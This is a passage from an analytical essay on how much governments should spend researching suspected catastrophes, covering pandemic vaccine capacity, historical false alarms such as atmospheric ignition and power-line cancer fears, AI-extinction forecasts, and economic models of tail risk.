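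The expected loss depends heavily on the maximum severity assumed. With an exponent of −0.71, the average would be infinite without a cap. Glennerster and colleagues set the cap at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, based on a high and disputed estimate of 100 million deaths from the 1918 influenza. A pandemic that bad would kill about 140 million people in a year today. Under their formula, it has only about a 0.06% chance of happening in any year but accounts for roughly a third of expected deaths.

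Removing the cap on severity, so that it can go as high as human extinction, raises the expected loss from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion a year. Halving the frequency of epidemics instead lowers the original estimate to $356 billion. The highest reported figure, $2.1 trillion, comes from lowering the discount rate to 2%, which gives future losses more weight without changing the yearly danger.

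### A $60 billion vaccine programme

Glennerster and colleagues also estimated the cost of one remedy, building vaccine factories and securing supplies before they are needed. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic.

It would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, far more than there are people. The surplus is needed because nobody knows in advance which vaccines will work. A third of the capacity would be for mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, and the rest for older types. In the model, if a type of vaccine succeeds, only 30% of its capacity is already set up for a winning product. Another 40% can switch after two to six months, and the remaining 30% is useless in that pandemic. There is also a 20%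 chance that no vaccine works. Between pandemics, companies would rent the factories to make other vaccines, which would recover part of the cost.

The study compares this with waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible. Both plans eventually vaccinate the same number of people, but preparing in advance does so about seven months sooner. It raises the expected benefit from $246 billion to $785 billion and the expected cost, after rental income, from $15 billion to $50 billion. The net gain is $504 billion, counting only the next significant pandemic.

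| Assumption | Net gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $504 billion |
| Epidemics half as frequent | $293 billion |
| Epidemics twice as frequent | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the harm instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
| No cap on severity short of extinction | $1,255 billion |

The gain stays large when any one assumption changes. Waiting would become the better choice only if epidemics were 20 times rarer than the study assumes. That margin is reassuring because the probability of an epidemic is so uncertain, but several assumptions could be wrong at once.

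The paper also compares programmes of different sizes. Spending $30 billion at the start would yield a net gain of $303 billion, or about $10 for each dollar of initial investment. A second $30 billion adds $201 billion, or nearly $7 per dollar. A further $53 billion, for a total of $113 billion, adds another $201 billion, or less than $4 per dollar. Returns diminish, but on these figures even the largest programme is too small. The paper stops at $60 billion partly because a bigger programme might run into political limits or rising construction costs that the model leaves out.

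A single country could also gain by acting alone. The United States would be $61 billion better off, or $183 per person, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 per person.

The calculation depends on reserve factories working when they are needed. During Covid-19, Emergent BioSolutions, which had contracts to keep vaccine capacity in reserve, contaminated the Johnson & Johnson vaccine it was supposed to supply. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using reserve factories to make other vaccines so that faults show up early. They do not model the chance that much of the reserve fails at once, which seems a real risk for equipment that may not be needed in a pandemic for decades.

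### What worked in 2020

Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in record time, in large part because of earlier research. Government researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus, had learned how to hold the spike protein on the virus's surface in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines both used that discovery. Moderna gave its first trial dose on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

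Lalani and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2023, traced $337 million of American public money that went into mRNA vaccine research before the pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity for 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months earlier would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. The research would therefore have paid for itself about 40 times over if it had brought that capacity forward by a single day.

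The comparison somewhat overstates the return on research because it counts only the work that turned out to matter. A fair estimate would also include the unsuccessful vaccine research that governments funded. But even if the successful work had been only 1% of the whole portfolio, bringing vaccines forward by a few days would have paid for all of it.

Preparation for production did much worse. Making enough vaccine for 70% of the world took roughly two years from the discovery of the virus, and most of the delay came after regulators had approved the first vaccines. Stockpiled influenza antivirals didn't work against a coronavirus. Few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines, because children still needed the childhood ones. The 2005 plan's goal of vaccine for everyone within six months was sensible, but most of its money went to preparing for influenza.

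This is the nearsightedness problem that Ord described. A method for making many vaccines, or knowledge about a whole family of viruses, can help against a disease nobody has seen yet, while a stockpile of one drug usually can't. General-purpose factories would have helped too, so the record supports flexible preparation as much as research.

### Spending before and after Covid-19

At 4% interest, $60 billion costs $2.4 billion a year, so the full vaccine programme would cost about $7.4 billion a year. That is more than the 2016 commission wanted for all pandemic preparation, but only about 1% of the expected loss. Reported spending on preparedness since Covid-19 is roughly $10 billion a year, so funding the programme from it would leave only about $2.6 billion a year for disease surveillance, laboratories and health services.

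At their peak, factories made 580 million doses of mRNA Covid-19 vaccine a month. Even at that rate, giving two doses each to 70% of the world would take more than a year and a half. Glennerster and colleagues reported that owners began closing some of this capacity or converting it to other uses soon after the emergency, as demand fell.

American policy then moved further away from mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled its contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million and fund other vaccine technologies instead. Those 22 projects were worth more than all the public money Lalani and colleagues had traced to mRNA vaccine work before 2020.

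International preparation has continued with less American involvement. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it does not commit any country to a fixed contribution. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the organisation in January 2026.

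## Are early efforts usually too small?

Asteroid searches and pandemic preparation both received less money than advisers recommended, but both dangers were already known to be real. If governments usually spend too little on suspected dangers, they should also have spent too little on the ones that turned out to be harmless. The six dangers below were all unproven when people first spent time or money studying them. Some were false alarms, and scientists still don't know whether others are real.

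### A bomb that might ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley to work out how to build nuclear bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. That would release more energy, and the reaction might spread around the world. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled sitting down with the problem and finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory.

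The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Hot air loses energy quickly as radiation, and the physicists found that these losses always exceeded the gains, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than they expected. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, but no bomb they were planning could heat enough air to those temperatures. When they wrote up the work after the war, they still thought more research was desirable.

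In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of catastrophe were slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. But anyone who believed the figure should have wanted more checking, because the world had about 2.3 billion people, and a one in three million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of roughly 770 lives.

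Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that the 1942 calculation was not checked well enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. Top scientists also made serious mistakes in similar work. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got one three times as large, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the yield. That error concerned the size of the explosion from a bomb everyone expected to work, so it doesn't show that the 1942 calculation was fragile. But a second, independent team would have cost almost nothing compared with the roughly $1.8 billion the wartime project spent in its last three years.

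### Supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer

In the late 1960s the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner, which manufacturers hoped would lead to a fleet of 500 to 800. The planes would fly about 20 kilometres up, where their exhaust could linger for years. In March 1971 a government advisory board convened experts in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss the environmental effects. The experts voted down by a wide margin a motion that the effect of the engines' nitrogen oxides on ozone "may not be neglected".

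Soon afterwards the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that the exhaust from 500 planes could destroy between 3% and 23% of the ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light, depending on how far the exhaust spread up and down. Congress had stopped funding the prototypes that spring, after a debate mostly about cost, noise and national priorities, but in the autumn it ordered a study of the ozone question, to be finished by the end of 1974. According to *Pollution of the stratosphere*, a condensed report came out in January 1975, just after the deadline.

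The study concluded that nitrogen oxides from the planes would reduce ozone. One of its models gave an average loss of 12% worldwide and 25% in the worst-affected places. It recommended redesigning engines to emit a sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) reports that new measurements of chemical reactions then led models from 1978 to 1980 to predict that the planes would increase ozone. Better measurements reversed that result, and by 1988 the predicted loss was about the same as in 1974. A government that had waited until 1979 for better science would have been reassured by a prediction that scientists soon abandoned.

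Nobody tested the prediction, because only a few Concordes flew regularly. The study's most useful result may have been its 1973 finding about a different danger, that chlorine also destroys ozone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland drew on some of the researchers' concepts to show that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. NASA took over the research in 1976 and, by Johnston's account, "discovered a major surprise about every couple of years". Johnston had helped raise the original alarm, so he was not a neutral judge, but the chlorine work did lead to the 1987 international agreement to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons.

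### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The group planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of what followed, describes how another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. Berg held off, and in 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

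About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to handle the possible biological hazards of recombinant DNA research. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* weighs these hazards against the new methods' "remarkable potential" for research. Most participants wanted the work to continue under safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued such rules in 1976 and relaxed them substantially in December 1978.

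Scientists could learn how dangerous recombinant DNA research was only by doing some of it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the NIH director of the time, quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky asking how anyone could find out without experimenting and taking at least a little risk. The NIH funded some experiments to assess the danger. In the best known, scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened bacteria and exposed animals to the bacteria.

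Critics say the NIH designed this experiment to reassure people. The environmental magazine Grist quotes a transcript of the planning discussions in which one participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." Another conceded that testing known pathogens would make more scientific sense. Grist also reports that some animals developed tumours even though the bacteria were weakened. A test that its planners chose partly for its publicity value is weak evidence of safety. Laboratories and drug companies have now used the technique for half a century without causing an epidemic of the kind that people feared in 1975, which is much better evidence.

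### Nuclear winter

Before 1982, studies of nuclear war concentrated on blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen and John Birks then pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce enough smoke to block sunlight for weeks. The next year five scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that even a war using 100 megatons of explosive power could cool the land by 36 to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and that temperatures would take months to recover. They called this nuclear winter, and it could starve people even in countries that had not been bombed.

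Critics soon pointed out that the calculation's climate model treated the planet as either all land or all ocean and ignored the seasons. In 1984 the National Academy of Sciences found the idea plausible but declined to endorse any particular figure. According to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review for Congress, the federal government spent about $3.5 million on research into the theory in fiscal year 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986. Some scientists told GAO that this was too little to get answers soon enough. The White House science office complained that GAO was giving the theory more credit than it deserved.

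Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, found that research on nuclear winter had nearly stopped by the end of the Cold War in 1991. It revived in 2007, when scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Most of the newer studies predict worldwide effects even from a small war, but one by the Los Alamos laboratory found almost none. After four decades, researchers still disagree, largely about how much would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft, which nobody can test directly.

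### Power lines and cancer

Electric power produces weak magnetic fields around cables and appliances. Some population studies had linked stronger fields to cancer, and the public was worried. In 1992 Congress authorised $65 million over five years for a research programme, with half to come from outside the federal government. The National Research Council's *Research on Power-Frequency Fields Completed Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1999) estimates that the programme spent about $41 million in four years. The programme paid for 61 biology projects and 12 engineering projects.

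The most useful studies repeated earlier experiments that had apparently found effects, and every repetition gave a negative or unclear result. Nearly all the relevant animal studies were negative too, including one that used fields of up to 5,000 microtesla, more than 10,000 times the level in a typical home. The government's environmental health institute, which ran the biology research, told Congress in 1999 that the evidence for a cancer risk was "weak", according to EC&M's *NEMA Comments on EMF Report to Congress*. An expert group assembled by the institute still classed the fields as a "possible" cause of cancer, but the National Research Council thought the research did not support that label.

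The Council thought a full budget would have allowed several laboratories to repeat the same experiments, which might have settled more questions. But it also found that money had been wasted. Engineers began many projects without knowing what effect they were looking for, and teams measured people's exposure while others were still working out how to measure it. The biologists worked under ordinary research grants, which let them change direction and did not require them to deliver complete reports. Better management might have achieved as much as filling the $24 million shortfall.

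### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread almost unopposed.

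A group of scientists wrote a 299-page technical report on mirror bacteria. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away and would take a large investment. Some of them had hoped to build one and gave up the plan. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows it would be safe, and that funders make clear they will not pay for it. Further meetings followed in 2025, including in Paris and Manchester.

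Very few people have a stake in making these organisms yet, so stopping now would cause little disruption. It would be much more disruptive to stop if an industry depended on them.

| Suspected danger | Early effort | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bombs igniting the atmosphere | A few physicists | First answer in 1942, fuller work by 1946 | False alarm |
| Supersonic aircraft destroying ozone | A federal programme that filled 11 volumes | 1971–1975 | Models predicted a loss, but the fleet was never built |
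| Recombinant DNA spreading disease | About 150 people at Asilomar, then NIH rules and experiments | Main rules relaxed within four years | No epidemic of the kind feared |
| Nuclear winter | $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986 | Mostly 1982–1991, revived in 2007 | Unresolved |
| Power-line fields causing cancer | About $41 million and 73 projects | About four years | Probably a false alarm |
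| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists and a 299-page report | Since 2024 | Unresolved |

### Three meanings of "too small"

People who call an effort too small may mean that it received less than experts asked for, less than a law required, or less than a cost-benefit study would support. A programme can fail one of these standards while meeting another.

Research on nuclear winter and power lines fell short of what experts wanted, which is the first standard. That standard doesn't fit the other four cases well. The physicists of 1942 needed time and independent checking rather than a budget. Biologists in 1975 mostly asked for safety rules, and the scientists worried about mirror bacteria mostly asked for restraint. The experts at Boulder voted that supersonic aircraft were nothing to worry about, so by their standard any research budget would have been too large.

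Only the power-line programme's funding fell below a sum written into law, by 37%. But Congress had only authorised that sum, which allowed the agency to receive it without requiring anyone to provide it. The law on supersonic aircraft set a deadline, which the researchers missed by only weeks. The 2005 asteroid law is a clearer failure, because it gave NASA a goal but no money to reach it.

The third standard matters most, and it is the hardest to apply here. Detailed cost-benefit studies exist for asteroid searches and vaccine factories, and spending on both was well below what those studies supported. None of these six efforts had a budget based on such a study, so a rough calculation has to do.

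The $41 million spent on power-line research is roughly $85 million in today's money, and the full $65 million budget would be about $135 million. Suppose that in 1992 there was a 2% chance that the fields were killing 50 Americans a year, and that research could have led to cheap changes that halved the toll for 20 years, saving 500 lives. The expected benefit is 2% of that, or 10 lives. At the current official value of $14.2 million per life, that is $142 million, just enough to justify the full budget. If the chance was only 1%, the expected benefit is $71 million, which is less than even the smaller amount spent. A reasonable person in 1992 might have guessed either probability.

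The same calculation for nuclear winter gives a clearer answer. The two years of funding come to about $27 million in today's money, roughly what officials would pay to prevent two deaths. If a nuclear famine could kill a billion people, research that lowered its probability by one in 100 million would prevent 10 deaths on average. The research therefore looks underfunded if somebody would have acted on it, which was doubtful. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the theory only strengthened the case for deterrence, and Scouras and colleagues list impractical policy proposals among the reasons interest faded. They still recommend a sustained research programme, and decisions about targeting or food reserves could plausibly depend on the results.

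Funders sometimes gave less than experts asked for. There is much weaker evidence that they gave less than the research was worth, and the best of it comes from work on asteroids and vaccines, where the danger was never in doubt.

### Why governments might neglect these dangers

Economists would expect some neglect because the benefits of such research go to everyone, including countries that pay nothing. Suppose research has logarithmic returns, so that spending *z* dollars is worth *k* ln *z* to the world. The last dollar is then worth *k*/*z*, and the world as a whole should spend until that equals one dollar, at *z* = *k*. A country that receives a share *s* of the benefit will stop earlier, when *sk*/*z* equals one dollar:

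*z* = *sk*

The United States has about a quarter of the world's income and 4% of its people. Acting only for itself, it would spend between a quarter and a twenty-fifth of the right amount, depending on whether the danger mainly threatens wealth or lives. Every country with a smaller share would then have no reason to add anything. This matches the history of asteroid searches, which the United States has mostly paid for. It is a weaker explanation for power lines, where the budget fell short even though Americans would have received most of the benefit.

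Voters may also give politicians little reason to prevent disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared presidential election results with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but not where preparedness spending did. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

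This is good evidence about floods and storms, which are common enough for voters to compare relief with prevention. It is less direct evidence about research, which rarely happens in a voter's own county, or about disasters that have never happened. The $15 figure also applies to an extra dollar spent when spending was very low, and later dollars would probably do less.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the law professor Jonathan Wiener argues that societies neglect the rarest disasters for three reasons. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so one that nobody remembers attracts little concern. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths. And the threat of lawsuits or punishment does little to deter whoever might cause a catastrophe, because afterwards there may be no courts left to hold them responsible.

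The budgets in these cases give Wiener's point about numbness some support. In today's money, research on whether power lines might slightly increase cancer received about $20 million a year, while research on nuclear winter, which could starve a large part of humanity, received about $16 million in 1986. The point about memory fits less well. Nobody remembered an ozone collapse in 1971, yet Congress ordered a study within months of the first calculations. Alarming research and press coverage can apparently take the place of experience for a while. They did for nuclear winter too, until the Cold War ended and attention moved elsewhere, even though both sides still had thousands of warheads.

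### Interested experts and hindsight

Most claims that a field is underfunded come from people who work in it. The scientists who told GAO that nuclear winter research needed more money would have received some of it. They may well have been right, because specialists know best what remains undone. But specialists in nearly every field can list useful work that they can't afford to do. A count of programmes that received less than experts requested would probably show underfunding everywhere, including in fields that deserved cuts.

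Experts can also lean the other way. The gathering that voted at Boulder in 1971 included aircraft specialists, and the physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere wanted to build the bomb. A funder should therefore ask what an expert stands to gain from an answer, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether an early effort was the right size. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical event ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who had not been told. In 1942 Oppenheimer called the idea of burning the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to warn Compton. Bethe laughed at the idea when Horgan asked him about it in 1991, after many hundreds of nuclear tests. The power-line programme is easy to mock now for the same reason, but Congress funded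 it in 1992 partly to find out whether the lines were harmless.

The historical record is also incomplete in a way that exaggerates how often early research was too small. Suppose 100 dangers come under suspicion and 10 are real. Four of the 10 become disasters, and investigators conclude each time that there had been too little research. Prevention works for the other six, but historians remember only one of those. They also remember five of the 90 false alarms. Someone who studies the remembered cases will find 10 dangers, including five that were real and four that became disasters that more research might have prevented. In the full set, 10% were real and 4% became disasters.

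Leaving out forgotten successes and forgotten false alarms makes past funders look more negligent than they were, but nobody knows by how much. A forgotten success may have needed only a modest early effort, or it may have resulted from a generous one. A forgotten false alarm usually means that a funder spent money they would rather have spent elsewhere.

These six cases have the same weakness, since all of them were prominent enough to leave documents behind. For four of them there is some answer about whether the danger was real, and only the ozone danger looks real, if the models are right. Even if those four were a random sample, one in four would be consistent with a true share of real dangers anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

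### What a fair sample would need

A better test would choose its cases before looking at what happened to them. A researcher could list every hazard that first received a congressional hearing between, say, 1950 and 1990, including those that never received funding. For each one, the researcher would record how likely experts thought it was at the time, what they asked for, what they got, and what else the funder could have bought. People who had not seen the budgets would then judge whether each danger was real, using the same waiting period for every case.

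The sample would have to be large, because real dangers are probably a small minority. If about 10% of suspected dangers are real, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points requires around 140 cases. Even a large sample wouldn't be enough to show that more money would have helped, since governments may give bigger budgets to the dangers that look worst. The most convincing comparison would be between proposals that reviewers rated almost equally, one narrowly funded and the other narrowly rejected. Differences in what people later knew about the dangers, and in what they did about them, would then be more likely to come from the money.

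## Can a budget be set when the probability is a guess?

A funder facing a new danger has to set a budget long before anyone knows how often such dangers turn out to be real. Without a track record, the probability has to come from someone's judgement, and judgements differ enormously.

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

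| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest figure in the table is at least 100 times the lowest, and expected loss varies by the same factor. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

### Why a track record doesn't help

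In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) praise the tournament but think governments should not use its results. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by combining impact counts with physics. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths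 AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only for current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

The remaining source for a probability is people's judgement. People who have predicted elections well may deserve trust about the next election, but their record is weak evidence that they can predict an event unlike any they have forecast. Scores also fail to identify people who exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

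They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low because, they say, anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That rule is fair for restrictions, but a research budget needs an estimate that is not biased in either direction.

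Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so the view is not neutral, but there is a good argument for it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the probability were too low to matter, whether or not it states one.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, which is that AI risk has no obvious "do nothing" case. An asteroid has a clear chance of hitting the Earth if nobody intervenes. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable partly because customers want that. A funder needs to know how much the money would change the risk, and even a perfect estimate of the total risk wouldn't provide that.

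Averaging the guesses is of limited help because the highest guess can dominate the result. If the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the average is 5.05%, and almost all of it comes from the higher figure. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. For a single decision based on expected loss, 5.05% is still the right number, but the wide gap between the two figures is a reason to pay for a study that could show which is closer to the truth.

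### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. In one thought experiment, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to kill a billion people by secret means if the victim refuses. If the victim thinks there is a one in a million chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the calculation favors handing over the wallet. If the victim lowers the probability to one in a trillion, the stranger can raise the expected loss again by threatening more people.

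Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the argument that if a possible loss is large enough, any probability above zero outweighs everything else. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the claim that AI risk should be society's top priority because extinction would prevent all future lives.

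In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) shows that a formula economists commonly use for well-being has the same flaw. It treats having nothing left to consume as infinitely bad. Under that formula, a society that could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰.

A low probability is not a problem in itself. Morrison's estimate of a one in a million yearly risk of dying in an asteroid impact is based on craters and telescope counts, while the stranger's threat has no evidence behind it. A funder who thinks a programme has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe usually can't rule out an equal chance that it causes one, so there is no reason to think the money would help on balance.

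The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% are much too high to count as Pascal's mugging. The chance that one grant makes the difference is far smaller. It is about one in 10 million if the danger has a 1% chance of being real, research on it has a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, and the grant provides a ten-thousandth of that research. But people can examine and dispute each of those three numbers, which they can't do with the stranger's threat.

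### When the worst cases dominate

Enormous expected losses can also arise from ordinary statistics. Suppose the chance of losing more than a given amount halves each time the amount doubles. Losses of $1 trillion to $2 trillion then add as much to the expected loss as losses of $2 trillion to $4 trillion, and each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the total is infinite. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the chance of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If the chance instead fell to a quarter with each doubling, each band would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite. The pandemic formula that Glennerster and colleagues used has a fat tail, which is why they had to cap the severity.

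Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance produces fat tails by itself. Let *y* be the growth of consumption between now and the distant future, measured as a logarithm, so that a catastrophe is a large negative *y*. Suppose *y* follows a bell curve with a known centre μ but an unknown width. Someone who estimates the width from *n* observations should no longer use a bell curve to predict *y*, but a wider one:

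*f*(*y*) ∝ [1 + (*y* − μ)²/(*n*ν)]^(−(*n* + *k*)/2)

Here ν is the variance of the observations and *k* reflects what people knew beforehand. Under this curve the chance of a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. Meanwhile the value of an extra dollar to the impoverished survivors grows exponentially, as e^(−γ*y*), where γ is again the measure of risk aversion. The exponential always wins in the end, so for any γ above zero and any finite number of observations:

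∫ e^(−γ*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y* = ∞

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Strictly, there is no limit to the amount society would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. This is because nobody can learn how often extreme events happen from a record that contains hardly any of them. Weitzman concludes that the vaguer a small probability of disaster is, the less safe it is to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same vagueness that governments should not act on the estimate.

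To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption can't fall below some floor. The floor depends on λ, which measures how highly people value the survival of civilisation compared with their present consumption. If γ is 2, Weitzman's equations imply that removing a probability *q* of the end of civilisation is worth this share of consumption:

*w* = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

With *q* at 0.5%, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption if λ is 1,000, 33% if λ is 100, and 5% if λ is 10. Studies of individual lives suggest a λ of roughly 100, but nobody knows the right value for a whole civilisation, so the formula can't set a budget.

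Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Physical knowledge often limits the worst case. Nordhaus used ice cores to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Any such limit removes the infinity if the damage is limited too. Nordhaus also looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the chance of a fall follows a power law with exponent *k* (a different *k* from Weitzman's), the theorem holds only when γ is greater than 1 + *k*. Most estimates of *k* were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, γ must be more than 4, which Nordhaus thought was higher than people normally show.

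This historical evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus's own estimate of *k* was 2.36, so a γ of 3.4 would be enough. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, note that researchers in finance and macroeconomics usually put γ between 2 and 5. Also, none of the falls was a worldwide collapse.

Nordhaus also objects that the dismal theorem includes no policies, and this objection matters more for budgets. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between programmes, however much they add to the expected loss. A funder should therefore count only the losses that the money might avert.

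The two economists' positions later seemed closer. Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form, and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

### Why a high risk can make safety worth less

It seems obvious that a more probable danger deserves more money. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this for people who care mainly about humanity's long future. In a model that Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, takes from Ord, every century of human life is worth *v*, and in every century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

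*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand. Now suppose a programme cuts the risk by a fraction *f*, in this century only. It raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because people saved from a high risk now will face the same high risk in the next century. If a research programme instead cuts the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points, it is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

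The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the gain is 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the gain is only about 0.1 centuries, however low the risk falls afterwards. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, since later technologies may be more destructive than today's, but he does not examine the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period.

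Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing these risks has astronomical value, but an ordinary research budget doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose a century is worth only what the world produces in it, at about $100 trillion a year. Reducing this century's risk by one part in 100,000 would then be worth $100 billion. For a funder who counts only people alive today, a higher risk is still a stronger reason to work on reducing it. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 160 million of 8 billion people on average, compared with 16 million if the risk is 2%.

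### Catastrophes compete for the same money

Martin and Pindyck show that governments can go wrong by judging large programmes one at a time. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. A society with γ = 2 would give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them. It would give up only 60% to prevent both, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

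Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each programme passes the usual test, because 35% is less than 40%. Welfare in the example is −(1/*C*₀ + 1/*C*₁), where *C*₀ is consumption today and *C*₁ is consumption at the later date.

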